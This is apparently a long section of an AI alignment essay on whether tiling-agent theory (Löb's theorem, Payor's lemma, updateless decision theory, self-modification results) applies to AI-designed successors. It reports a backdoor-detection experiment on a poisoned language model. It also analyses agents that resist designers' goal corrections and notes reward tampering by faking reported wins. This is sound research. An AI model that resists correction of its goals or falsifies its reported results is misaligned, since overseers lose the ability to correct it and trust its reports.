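As Section 2 noted, a successor needs to be legible only to the AI that designs it. But AI models currently have a limited advantage over people at reading trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained two small language models and poisoned one so that it wrote gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra had to find the poisoned model by reading the weights as text. It succeeded in all 10 attempts when the researchers had poisoned the model throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they had poisoned it afterwards,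 a result that could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model did. A predecessor that understood this much might know that something was wrong with its successor without knowing what.

Designed systems are easier to read, even for a reader less capable than the designer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, could not write a strong Breakout network, but it translated Astra's perfectly. This is hopeful for people, who might be able to have a weaker AI they trust explain a stronger one's designs. However, Astra's network followed a very simple strategy, and Astra had not tried to hide anything.

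A much larger program might not be legible even to the AI that wrote it. Weng discusses this as "coupling complexity", the number of rules, tests and past decisions an agent has to consider together when it makes a change. The number of lines matters less, since a well-organised program of 500 lines can be easier to maintain than one of 80 lines in which every line affects all the others. If an agent only ever adds rules, the program eventually becomes too tangled for the agent to maintain.

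If any two rules in a 10,000-rule program might interact, there are 49,995,000 pairs to check. If the author divides the rules into 100 modules of 100, and the modules affect each other only through fixed connections, there are 495,000 pairs within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules, a hundredth of the original total. An author that cares about legibility would accept some loss of performance to keep the modules separate, while one that cares only about performance would connect them wherever that improved it.

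Codex's Breakout program is already slightly hard to follow. Once the score reaches 432, the program sometimes uses a paddle position two pixels away from where the paddle appears to be. The reason isn't clear from the design alone, though Codex could look it up in its record of the experiments. In the Atari experiments, Weng told the agents to simplify their code after every new best score and check that the score had not fallen. An AI designing its successor could do the same, but it would have to keep this up across a far larger program, probably written by many copies that each saw only a part.

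For the 2013 argument, the predecessor only needs to know the condition under which the successor acts. It could learn this from a small, simple part of the program, provided that no other part can act without that part. The rest of the program could be however complicated, or could contain a trained network, as in the hybrid successor of Section 3. The network's predictions would then need separate testing.

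### The cell that the argument needs

The argument needs a successor in the right-hand column with an explicit goal, but the successor need not be in the bottom row. A predecessor could use gradient descent, extract a readable program with an explicit goal, and satisfy premises 3 and 4. Giving up gradient descent is therefore unnecessary. It is also insufficient, because evolution strategies do without gradient descent and leave the successor just as opaque.

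Of these systems, the Ant controller comes closest. An AI wrote it without training a network, its rule is readable, and a formula in its code chooses between plans. But it does one narrow task using a ready-made simulator of its world, and it cannot evaluate changes to its own code or build another agent. The systems that can, such as Codex and Astra, are trained language models in the top left cell. So opaque systems can now write small legible ones, but none has written a legible system that could replace it.

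## What proof-based tiling results require of an engineered successor

Suppose an AI system eventually writes a legible successor that could replace it, and states its goal correctly. The oldest tiling results, from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, would apply to that successor only if both systems act on proofs. Such systems run into the Löbian obstacle, where a predecessor that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that relies on the same proof system.

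### An agent that acts only on proofs

A formal theory is a fixed list of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The agent in the 2013 paper uses a theory, T, that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A number can encode a proof, just as it can encode text in a computer, so T can also derive statements about what T proves.

Suppose the delivery scheduler from Section 1 has the goal G that every parcel arrives on time tomorrow, and it takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves G. The proof would have to start from axioms about roads, vans and loads. Nobody has such axioms for real roads, but the obstacle would remain even if somebody did.

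The scheduler now considers building a faster scheduler with the same theory, goal and rule. Building it is also an action, so the predecessor needs a proof in T that the successor will achieve G. It can read the successor's rule from the design, but it also needs line 2 of the argument in Section 1, for every action a:

> If T proves that a achieves G, then a achieves G.

The predecessor has to prove this in T, because it acts on nothing else.

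### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that, for any statement φ, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ.

1. Construct a sentence, L, that means "if T proves L, then φ". Arithmetic is rich enough to allow sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves "T proves L", because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two statements T can derive φ.
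3. T can reproduce step 2, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
4. With the assumption, this gives "if T proves L, then φ". But that is L, so T has now proved L.
5. By step 2, T proves φ.

Suppose plan 7 sends every van into the sea, and let φ be "plan 7 achieves G". If T proved the statement that the scheduler needs about plan 7, T would also prove that plan 7 delivers every parcel on time. The scheduler needs a corresponding statement for every plan, so any theory that let it approve the successor would also let it justify plan 7.

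The scheduler can't avoid this by proving that T will never prove anything so absurd. That would be a proof in T that T is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The scheduler could check the plans itself and approve a successor limited to those plans, but then the successor would save it no work.

The same difficulty arises with assistants. Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant uses the same theory and reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs proved before it can act. The machine can't act on the report alone. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can show that the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to write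 out, the machine can never act, even if it can easily show that the proof exists.

Designers can fix this case by letting the machine act on a proof that a proof exists. But this only lets the machine accept one result at a time. To approve a successor that acts for itself, the machine has to accept in advance every result the successor might reach.

### A chain of three successors

A predecessor can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory than its own. Let T+1 be T with the assumption that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem allows this because T+1 does not include this assumption about its own proofs. T+2 adds the same assumption about T+1, and so on.

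| Agent | Theory it uses | Theories its successor may use |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | T+3 | T+2, T+1 or T |
| First successor | T+2 | T+1 or T |
| Second successor | T+1 | T |
| Third successor | T | only theories weaker than T |

The chain ends with the third successor, which can't approve even an exact copy of itself. A predecessor could get a longer chain by starting with T+1000. It could also start with a theory that assumes the reliability of T+n for every whole number n, but its successor would have to use one particular T+n, and that n would limit how many more successors could follow.

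Each step down to a weaker theory also loses some theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts the heads off a monster that grows new ones by fixed rules. Every strategy eventually kills every hydra. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each hydra height separately, but not for all heights. The theory one level up proves the general statement. An agent that had to commit itself before it knew the hydra's height could therefore act on the stronger theory but not on Peano arithmetic.

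This loss is unlikely to matter to a delivery company. Writing down a theory with a billion levels also takes hardly more space than writing down one with ten, so if Christiano is right that only tens of modifications matter (Section 4), a predecessor could simply start with enough levels. The chain is less satisfactory as an account of trust, since each agent rejects a successor exactly as reliable as itself only because each successor must use a theory lower in the chain.

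### The two constructions of 2013

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an endless chain of agents in which none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. They found two technical solutions.

The first uses an infinite sequence of theories, U1, U2, U3, ..., each of which includes T and the assumption that the next theory is reliable. The simplest version fails. Raising every index in a U1 proof by one turns it into a U2 proof, and U1 can prove this. U1 therefore proves that its own results also hold in U2, and hence that they are true. By Löb's theorem, U1 is inconsistent.

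Under the repair, theory number n assumes that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory, then the next theory is reliable. Checking the condition for any single n is routine arithmetic, but T is too weak to prove it for all n, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. Each theory can therefore prove that the next is reliable, but it can't prove that raising every index is always allowed, so the fatal argument no longer works.

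The drawback is that U1 proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. Within U1, if the condition held for every n, the earlier argument would produce a contradiction. U1 therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that used U1 would never find the supposed contradiction, but it would accept a proof that used the inconsistency of ZF to conclude that some action is safe.

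In the second construction, which the paper calls parametric polymorphism, every agent uses the same theory, which contains a symbol, k, for an unspecified whole number. Under its extra axiom, if k is above zero, anything the theory proves is true once k − 1 replaces k. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for at least k − 1 steps.

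The theory is consistent when k = 0, because the axiom then makes no claim. If it is consistent when k is an ordinary whole number n, it is also consistent when k is n + 1, so k can be any whole number. But only someone outside the theory can use this argument. The agent can't prove that k is above zero, and k has no obvious meaning for it. Its safety proofs cover an unknown number of steps, but its owners wanted a proof that covers all of them.

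Yudkowsky described the constructions as partial solutions when he announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He thought the deeper problems, which the paper did not solve, involved probability and limited computing power. A proof remains valid whatever else an agent learns, but a new observation can lower the probability the agent assigns to something it was nearly sure of.

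### Weaver's reply

Weaver, who had attended a MIRI workshop on these questions, called the two constructions clever but said they had "a nonstandard flavor", which he thought was probably unavoidable unless the problem itself changed. His own solution replaces truth with assertibility, a weaker notion. A statement is assertible if a perfect rational justification for it exists. An agent may always infer "A is assertible" from "A", but it has no general rule for inferring "A" from "A is assertible".

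Without that rule, a theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible, and Löb's theorem does not make it inconsistent. Weaver then lets "A is assertible" permit any action that A would permit. This solves the assistant problem, because the machine can infer "A is assertible" from "the assistant proved A" and act on that. The machine must give up some ordinary logic, since it may not assume that every statement either is or is not assertible.

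A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve, and here Weaver also needs unspecified numbers. The first agent acts only after a proof that G is assertible κ₁ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that ... G". Its successor needs κ₂ layers, the next agent κ₃, and each number is one more than the next. The first agent reasons as follows:

1. The successor acts only after proving that its action makes G assertible κ₂ times over.
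2. Whatever the successor proves is assertible.
3. So it is assertible that G is assertible κ₂ times over.
4. That makes κ₂ + 1 layers, which is κ₁, so the first agent may build the successor.

If κ₁ were 1,000, the 1,001st agent would have zero layers and the next would have no possible number. So ordinary whole numbers can't work for an endless chain. The axioms are still consistent, because any contradiction would come from a finite set of them, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. The countdown from T+3 to T is still there, but κ₁ hides it, as the symbol k does in the 2013 paper.

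He also offers a much simpler solution, which is to let the second agent think but not act. A self-modifying machine could likewise rewrite the part that searches for proofs but not the part that acts on them. This would not let a predecessor replace itself completely, but a company might prefer it for that reason.

### Giving up self-knowledge

Another approach changes the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, studies logics of knowledge and belief, in which "the agent believes φ" takes the place of "T proves φ". A version of the theorem holds for any agent that meets four conditions:

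- It can consider sentences that refer to themselves.
- It believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
- It believes everything that the logic proves.
- Whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

The most widely used logics of knowledge meet all four conditions and also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Under these assumptions, an agent that can consider self-referring sentences knows every statement, including the false ones. Ahrenbach removes the last condition, known as positive introspection, and proposes two logics in which Löb's theorem fails. In the stronger one, an agent believes a statement only if, as far as the agent can tell, it might know the statement.

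In one of Ahrenbach's example models, an agent believes that if it believes p, then p is true, yet it does not believe p. Löb's theorem forbids this combination, but Ahrenbach's logics allow it, so their agents can have confidence in their own beliefs without believing everything. The logics don't cover building a successor, and a proof-based agent could hardly adopt them. They drop positive introspection, the rule that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. If a proof-based agent's theory T proves a statement, T also proves that it does, because checking a proof is mechanical. The agent could lose positive introspection only by losing the ability to check proofs, which was the reason for using proofs.

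### Payor's program

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, changes what the predecessor has to prove and leaves the logic alone. The setting is a small puzzle from an earlier post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A program receives one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program. Do you accept it as your successor?

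The program should take the chocolate, and so should every successor it accepts, every successor those successors accept, and so on. Taking the chocolate stands for any behaviour people want to preserve.

A program that refuses all successors is safe but useless. One that accepts only exact copies of itself would reject a copy with a single renamed variable. A more promising program, X, accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is safe, Y is safe", but X then accepts every program, including unsafe ones. If Peano arithmetic proves that statement for some Y, X accepts Y, and because a safe program accepts only safe successors, the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication for every Y, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the statement for every Y.

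Payor starts with a program that accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. A good program takes the chocolate, as does every program in every chain of accepted successors that starts with it. When the program receives its own source code, it gets stuck:

1. To accept itself, it needs a proof in T that it is good.
2. It is good only if every program it accepts is good. So T would have to prove, for every Y, "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good".
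3. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. "Y is good" is plainly false, so T would have to prove that T never proves this falsehood.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only if it is inconsistent.

The program therefore rejects itself. Payor's remedy is to change the definition of "good". A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and if, whenever it accepts a successor, T proves that the successor is good in this same sense. The revised program accepts Y if T proves that Y is good by the new definition. Given its own source code, it reasons as follows:

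1. It takes the chocolate, because its code always answers yes.
2. Whenever it accepts a successor, T proves that the successor is good, because that is its rule for accepting one.
3. It therefore meets both conditions, so T proves that it is good and it accepts itself.

The definition of "good" refers to itself, but only inside a statement about what T proves, which is logically permissible. Löb's theorem shows that all definitions satisfying the same description are provably equivalent. A commenter had worried that many different definitions might satisfy it, so that a program would trust its copies but not similar programs, but withdrew the objection because of this result.

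The two programs give these answers, provided that T proves only true statements:

| Proposed successor | Original program | Revised program |
|---|---|---|
| Takes chocolate, accepts no successors | Accepts | Accepts |
| Refuses chocolate | Rejects | Rejects |
| Takes chocolate, accepts any successor | Rejects | Rejects |
| The original program | Rejects | Accepts |
| The revised program | Rejects | Accepts |
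| Takes chocolate, accepts Y if T proves that T proves Y good | Rejects | Rejects |

The last program is harmless if T is reliable, since a proof that a proof exists is then as good as the proof itself. The revised program still rejects it, because T can't prove in general that a proof exists whenever T proves that one does. For a similar reason, the revised program rejects a successor that searches for proofs in T+1. It can accept one that searches for proofs in T much faster or more cleverly, so a proof-based successor could improve a great deal, but not by adopting stronger axioms.

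The revised program also can't prove that all its descendants will take the chocolate. It can prove only that each new successor will come with a proof. People can conclude that all the descendants will take it if they believe that T proves only truths. If the program accepts B, then T proves that B is good, so B takes the chocolate. When B accepts C, T proves that C is good too, and the same reasoning applies to every later successor. Each step assumes that T is reliable, which the program can't prove.

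For building a safe chain of successors, this method is much cleaner than relying on a false belief about set theory or a number without a value. But Payor calls it brittle, because it works only where a designer can insert one more layer of proof just before the successor's own search. Payor thinks Löbian difficulties arise because formal systems do not account properly for self-knowledge, and hopes that better foundations would make such adjustments unnecessary. Payor also says that someone had proposed the basic idea thirteen years earlier.

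A commenter asked whether a high probability of safety would be enough, instead of certainty. If the first successor has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 1 per cent, however long the chain. Payor agreed that a realistic system might need something like this, but asked what reason anyone would have to trust the probabilities.

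### Where the obstacle binds

All these solutions are for cases where the predecessor insists on a proof, in a fixed theory, that whatever its successor does will achieve the goal, and where the successor also chooses its actions by proof. Few designers would insist on this. The four-legged robot program in Section 5, for example, scores simulated movements and picks the best. The program doesn't use proofs, so a predecessor that examined it would never have to ask whether unseen proofs are reliable.

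Even a designer who wants proofs can often avoid the Löbian obstacle. For example, Löb's theorem does not prevent a predecessor from proving that a pump controller will never let the pressure exceed its limit, because that proof is about valves and code. The obstacle appears when the predecessor's only reason to believe that an action serves the goal is that the successor has proved it does. This is most likely when the successor is much more capable than its predecessor and nobody can predict its plans, but it still requires the successor to act on proofs.

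People who approve the first engineered system need not face the obstacle either. They already believe that arithmetic proves only truths, so they can accept a system that acts on proofs in arithmetic without first proving from the same axioms that it is reliable. The obstacle would arise only when that system tried to approve a successor.

On the strict reading, the transition alone would therefore not make the 2013 results apply. AI designers would also have to build successors that act on proofs, and even then they could use Payor's rule or a long countdown. The results would still be useful to such designers as warnings. They show, for example, that the reasonable-sounding rule "accept Y if my safety implies Y's safety" accepts everything. Ordinary testing might not reveal this before the program had accepted something dangerous.

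Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach (Section 4) because, he explained, probabilistic tiling results seem strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions". The unspecified numbers and the false theorem about ZF show why the Löbian solutions can look suspicious. He would also check what happens to a tiling result when its assumptions are slightly wrong.

Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic belief, as Demski notes in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*. A scheduler can think that van 3 has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down, and that this estimate is very probably accurate, without having to expect a breakdown. But Löb's theorem does apply to a proof-based agent, which can prove its own reliability about a statement only if it can prove the statement itself.

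### Cooperation between agents

Demski still thinks Löb-style reasoning could matter for cooperation between agents, which he expects to play a part in important tiling results. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if T proves that the other will. If T proved that both cooperate, each would find the proof it needs and cooperate. This argument can be formalized in T, so by Löb's theorem T proves that both cooperate, and they do.

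The theorem that stops a predecessor from approving its successor also lets two unrelated agents cooperate. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* compares this cooperation to the chocolate puzzle. Refusing every successor is like always betraying the other player, and accepting only exact copies is like cooperating only with exact copies. The post uses the parallel to find a program that accepts a successor Y if arithmetic proves that Y can't go wrong sooner than the program itself can. Refusing chocolate counts as going wrong in one step, accepting a program that refuses it counts as going wrong in two, and so on. This program accepts itself, since it can't go wrong sooner than it does, and it also accepts every program that arithmetic proves safe.

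This kind of cooperation is fragile, however. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski observes that it can depend on which theories the agents use. Two agents might each be confident that both theories are reliable and still fail to cooperate because one theory is stronger.

Payor's Lemma may be more robust. On his website, Payor describes the idea as cooperating "when you can prove your opponents would cooperate if you did". Andrew Critch gives a short proof for groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Let C be "everyone cooperates", and let R be "if T proves C, then C". Each program cooperates if T proves R.

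1. If C is true, then R is true, because R only promises C.
2. T can prove step 1, so if T proves C, it also proves R.
3. If T proves R, then everyone cooperates, because that is how the programs work.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if T proves C, then C. This is R, so T has proved R.
5. Since T has proved R, it can also confirm that it has.
6. By step 3, everyone cooperates.

Critch's version needs about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for a proof that has to establish Löb's theorem first. Demski thinks this version will also be easier to extend to probabilities, although he asked readers to check the mathematics in his first attempt.

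These results could matter to the transition even if no successor ever acts only on proofs. Salib thinks AI systems might escape a race to train successors by making agreements (Section 2), and programs that cooperate because of what they can prove about each other are a small working model of such agreements. But the trained networks that would have to decide whether to start the race are too opaque for such proofs.

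## What tiling results for expected-utility agents require

An expected-utility agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by that outcome's probability and adds the results, then picks the action with the highest total. To choose a successor, such an agent only has to expect more utility from it than from the alternatives, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this. The agent doesn't have to prove that the successor will achieve the goal.

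### Why probabilities avoid the Löbian obstacle

Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in 2013, as Demski and colleagues recount. Löb's proof relies on a proof-based agent knowing its own proofs exactly, but an agent can know its own probabilities only to within some margin, which can be tiny but never zero.

Suppose the sentence L now means "if I give L a probability of at least 95 per cent, then φ". An agent that gives L exactly 95 per cent can't be sure that the figure isn't 94.999, so it can't be sure that the condition in L holds. To be sure, it would have to give L slightly more, say 95.001 per cent. The argument from Section 6 then shows only that φ follows if the agent gives L at least 95.001 per cent. Proving L would require showing that φ follows at 95 per cent, so the proof can't continue.

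The delivery scheduler can therefore trust its own judgement and still reject plan 7, which sends every van into the sea. It is certain that the plan will fail and knows that its probabilities for success and failure add up to 1, so it knows that it gives the plan almost no chance of success. The statement "if I give plan 7 a 95 per cent chance of success, it will succeed" is then true because its condition is false.

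Armstrong removed an obstacle to tiling, but he did not show that any particular agent tiles. To tile, an agent also needs a decision rule that it would not want to replace, and agents with the usual rules would want to replace them.

### Ten dollars on heads

In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules beforehand.

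| Agent | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that judges by its present situation refuses to pay, because once the coin has landed heads, paying the $10 gains it nothing. Before the flip, the same agent expects to be $45 better off on average if it becomes an agent that pays. It will make that change if it can edit its own code, and it would give up anything less than $45 for the chance to do so. The edit preserves its goal of getting money but changes its decision rule, so only the goal has tiled.

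Threats raise the same problem as Omega in a more realistic setting. Suppose an AI tries to stop a supplier from breaking a contract by threatening a lawsuit that would cost more than it could recover. Once the supplier has broken the contract, suing would only lose the AI money. An agent that decides case by case won't sue, and a supplier that knows this has no reason to take the threat seriously. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken it. Under either theory, the agent would refuse to sue or to pay Omega, so it has a reason to change its decision rule.

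### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it received its observations. It pays Omega because it still uses its prior, the probabilities it had before the flip. Since it already pays, it has no reason to turn itself into an agent that does.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, makes one choice at a time. For each observation o, it takes the action a with the highest value of

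> E(utility | I do a when I observe o)

where E is the average under the prior. UDT 1.1, from 2010, chooses a whole policy, which is a table with an action for every possible observation. It takes the policy π with the highest value of

> E(utility | my policy is π)

Dai made the change because an agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button two times, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows the prizes and which press it is making. Let q be the probability it assigns to pressing red the other time, regardless of what it presses now.

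- Red is worth 5q.
- Green is worth 10(1 − q).

Red is worth more than green when q is above 2/3. If q is 0.7, red is worth $3.50 and green $3.00, so UDT 1.0 presses red both times and gets $5. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and gets $10 by pressing green twice.

If the UDT 1.0 agent could edit itself during the first press, it would press green and force its second press to be green too. That is worth $10 instead of $3.50, so the agent does not tile. When q is below 2/3, it presses green even without the edit, and if it knows its other self reasons the same way, it gains nothing from the edit. The problem also disappears if the agent can't tell the two presses apart, because a single choice then determines both.

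### Fairness and the first two theorems

No agent would tile in a world that punished tiling, so every tiling theorem must assume that the world is fair in some way. Demski and colleagues first assume that a policy's value depends only on its effective behaviour, meaning what the agent outwardly does once all its self-edits have taken effect. Under this assumption, it is fair to penalise agents for walking east, because they can walk another way, but unfair to penalise them for being written in C++. Omega is fair in this sense because it rewards agents for being ready to pay, whatever their code.

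Theorem 1 says that, given fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification:

1. Take any policy that modifies the agent, such as "rewrite myself so that I pay Omega".
2. Some other policy has the same outward behaviour without the modification. Here it is "pay Omega".
3. By fairness, the two are equally good.
4. UDT 1.1 chooses among all policies, so the second was available from the start, and the modification gains nothing.

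The agent might still modify itself when it is indifferent, but by its own estimate the result would be just as good.

The theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in one enormous calculation and so has no later decisions to trust. Nobody could build a powerful agent this way. UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it leaves its other choices open when it makes one.

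Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0, but only in situations without coordination problems. It assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The buttons violate this assumption, because pressing green twice is the best policy, yet at q = 0.7 a single green press looks worse than a red one. Removing the self-modifications from the agent's policy leaves it just as good overall. When the assumption holds, each action in the resulting policy therefore looks at least as good too, so the agent can't strictly prefer to modify itself.

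Demski and colleagues also found this unsatisfying. The agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that the agent approves of its own decisions, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

### The third theorem

Theorem 3 replaces this assumption with several about how the agent reasons. To see how they fit together, suppose the delivery scheduler follows UDT 1.0 and has to decide whether to load its vans tonight or tomorrow. If there is fog tomorrow, it will also have to choose a route. Tonight it could edit its own code so that it is bound to take a particular route in fog. It expects the following numbers of parcels to arrive on time:

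| | Motorway | Back roads |
|---|---|---|
| Load tonight | 90 | 80 |
| Load tomorrow | 70 | 60 |

Loading tonight and editing in the motorway is worth 90. The theorem shows when the scheduler can expect to do as well without the edit. In the names of the assumptions, "argmax" means the option with the highest value.

1. **Fine-Grained Fairness:** forcing the motorway by an edit is worth exactly as much as choosing it tomorrow without one. With loading tonight, both are worth 90.
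2. No combination of loading time and route is worth more than the best in the table, which is also 90.
3. **Faith in Joint Argmax:** suppose the scheduler assumes only that tomorrow's route will be the one from the best combination, whichever that is. It still expects at least 90.
4. **Action Coordination:** the route from the best combination is also the one that looks best when the scheduler considers the route alone.
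5. **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the scheduler is certain that tomorrow it will take the route that looks best. It therefore already believes what line 3 assumed, and loading tonight without an edit is worth at least 90.

A further assumption, Limited Self-Modification, says that an edit fixes the response to only one observation, such as fog, and can't trigger further edits.

The scheduler never has to work out which route it will take. It relies on a general statement about how its later self chooses, so the theorem is an example of Vingean reflection. But an agent can know its own rule and still fail to tile. If the agent with the buttons fully understands its rule and is certain that it will press red the other time, red is the best choice for this press alone, but the best combination of presses includes green. Line 4 therefore fails, and the agent would rather change its rule.

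### What a designer can read and a trainer cannot

Knowledge of Decision Procedure says that for any observation o, the agent gives probability 1 to the statement

> my action on observing o is the one with the highest E(utility | I do a when I observe o)

This serves the same purpose as line 1 of the 2013 argument in Section 1, which is that the successor acts only when it has a proof.

An engineered successor could meet this assumption, because its designer would write the procedure that scores the available actions and takes the best one. The program for the four-legged robot in Section 5 contains a similar procedure. In a hybrid like those in Section 3, the procedure would still be readable, but Faith in Joint Argmax would depend on how well the trained network predicts.

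A predecessor that trains its successor has only test results to go on, because there is no such procedure to read. Test results leave some doubt, which the assumption does not allow. Suppose the scheduler is 97 per cent sure that its later self will pick the better route, and thinks that otherwise it will take the back roads. Loading tonight without an edit is then worth 0.97 × 90 + 0.03 × 80 = 89.7, and editing in the motorway is worth 90. The scheduler therefore prefers the edit, as it would in this example with any amount of doubt.

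A trained network could also be mistakenly certain that it follows the rule. It might then not modify itself, but the theorem would not apply, because the theorem requires the agent both to follow UDT 1.0 and to believe that it does. A legible design lets a predecessor establish both.

This is the most exact form of the claim that tiling theory will apply again after a transition. A predecessor could check an assumption in an engineered successor's code that it cannot establish for a trained successor. Legibility would not be enough, because even a perfectly legible successor that used causal decision theory would have a reason to rewrite itself before meeting Omega. The designer also has to choose the right decision rule. Action Coordination further requires that the agent's choices fit together, which depends partly on the situation it faces.

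### The gap between one edit and a new successor

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge their limits. The most important limit is probably Limited Self-Modification, under which Theorem 3 allows an edit to change only one response. If the scheduler has a thousand possible observations, replacing it with a new program could change a thousand responses at once. On the strict reading of "applies", the theorem therefore doesn't yet cover a predecessor that hands over to a newly designed successor, even a fully legible one.

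They think they could relax this restriction considerably, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent can learn from experience whether a temporary change was good, but not whether a permanent one was, because most of a permanent change's consequences are always still to come.

Faith in Joint Argmax is also very demanding. A chess player who met it would know how good their next move would be before finding it. In the example, the scheduler must expect 90 parcels from "whichever route turns out to be best". If it expected only 85, perhaps because it had never planned a route in fog, it would edit in the motorway. A predecessor is likely to have this kind of doubt about a successor that will work on problems the predecessor has never solved. Demski and colleagues say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimates have to be as good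 as if it knew its future actions.

The proof also uses expectations inside other expectations, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It can't know those probabilities exactly, so Armstrong's margin matters again. A 2013 framework by Paul Christiano and others handles such statements without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

Finally, Fine-Grained Fairness could fail in a transition if other agents predict the successor differently from how they predict its predecessor. Suppose a rival predicts highly capable systems by studying other highly capable systems, and simpler systems by studying simpler ones. It might then react differently to the same action depending on whether the predecessor forces it in advance or a capable successor chooses it, so the action's value would differ between the two cases.

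### Keeping a goal when every edit is possible

Some older results allow much larger edits but assume a better agent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that can replace its whole policy or its goal at any step, and assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Suppose that in the next 100 games it would win 60 if it kept its goal and 5 if it made the edit (these numbers are invented). Its decision depends on how it values the future:

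| Agent | Utility function it uses | Whose moves it expects | Keep the goal | Make the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have later | Its present self's | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self's | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | The present one | Its edited self's | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit and then has no reason to play well. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realise the edit will change how it plays, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses the edit. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal for its original goal, at least in the situations it reaches.

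Omohundro's argument that AI systems will protect their goals (Section 2) therefore holds only if the agent anticipates how an edit will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. The designer of an engineered successor could write both conditions into the successor's decision rule. Developers who train a network can't tell from the training procedure which of the three kinds of agent they will get, if any.

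The realistic agent resists designers who want to correct a badly chosen goal. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it will want to stop learning and keep the goal it started with. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened, since this leaves the utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the effect of every edit. Their environment responds only to what has already happened, which excludes predictors like Omega.

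### Small mistakes that grow

Real agents don't choose optimally. For example, the robot program in Section 5 tries only some of the possible movements, so it regularly misses better ones. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to the 2016 result when an agent's choices are only nearly optimal.

They found that a small mistake at the start can permit an enormous one later. Suppose the agent can gain at most 1 unit of utility per step, and counts each step as 0.9 times as important as the one before. It can then gain at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Suppose also that its first choice, including any edit to itself, is at most 0.1 worse than the best available.

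1. A loss that would count as δ at step t counts as only 0.9^(t−1) × δ at the first step.
2. Counted at the first step, the agent's total loss is at most 0.1.
3. So δ can be as large as 0.1/0.9^(t−1), up to the maximum of 10.

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10.00 |

From step 45, the agent could lose everything, while a nearly optimal agent that can't modify itself would still be within 0.1 of the best at that point. An agent that can modify itself may accept an edit that will ruin it in the distant future, because the damage looks negligible from the first step. The more heavily it discounts the future, the faster the possible loss grows.

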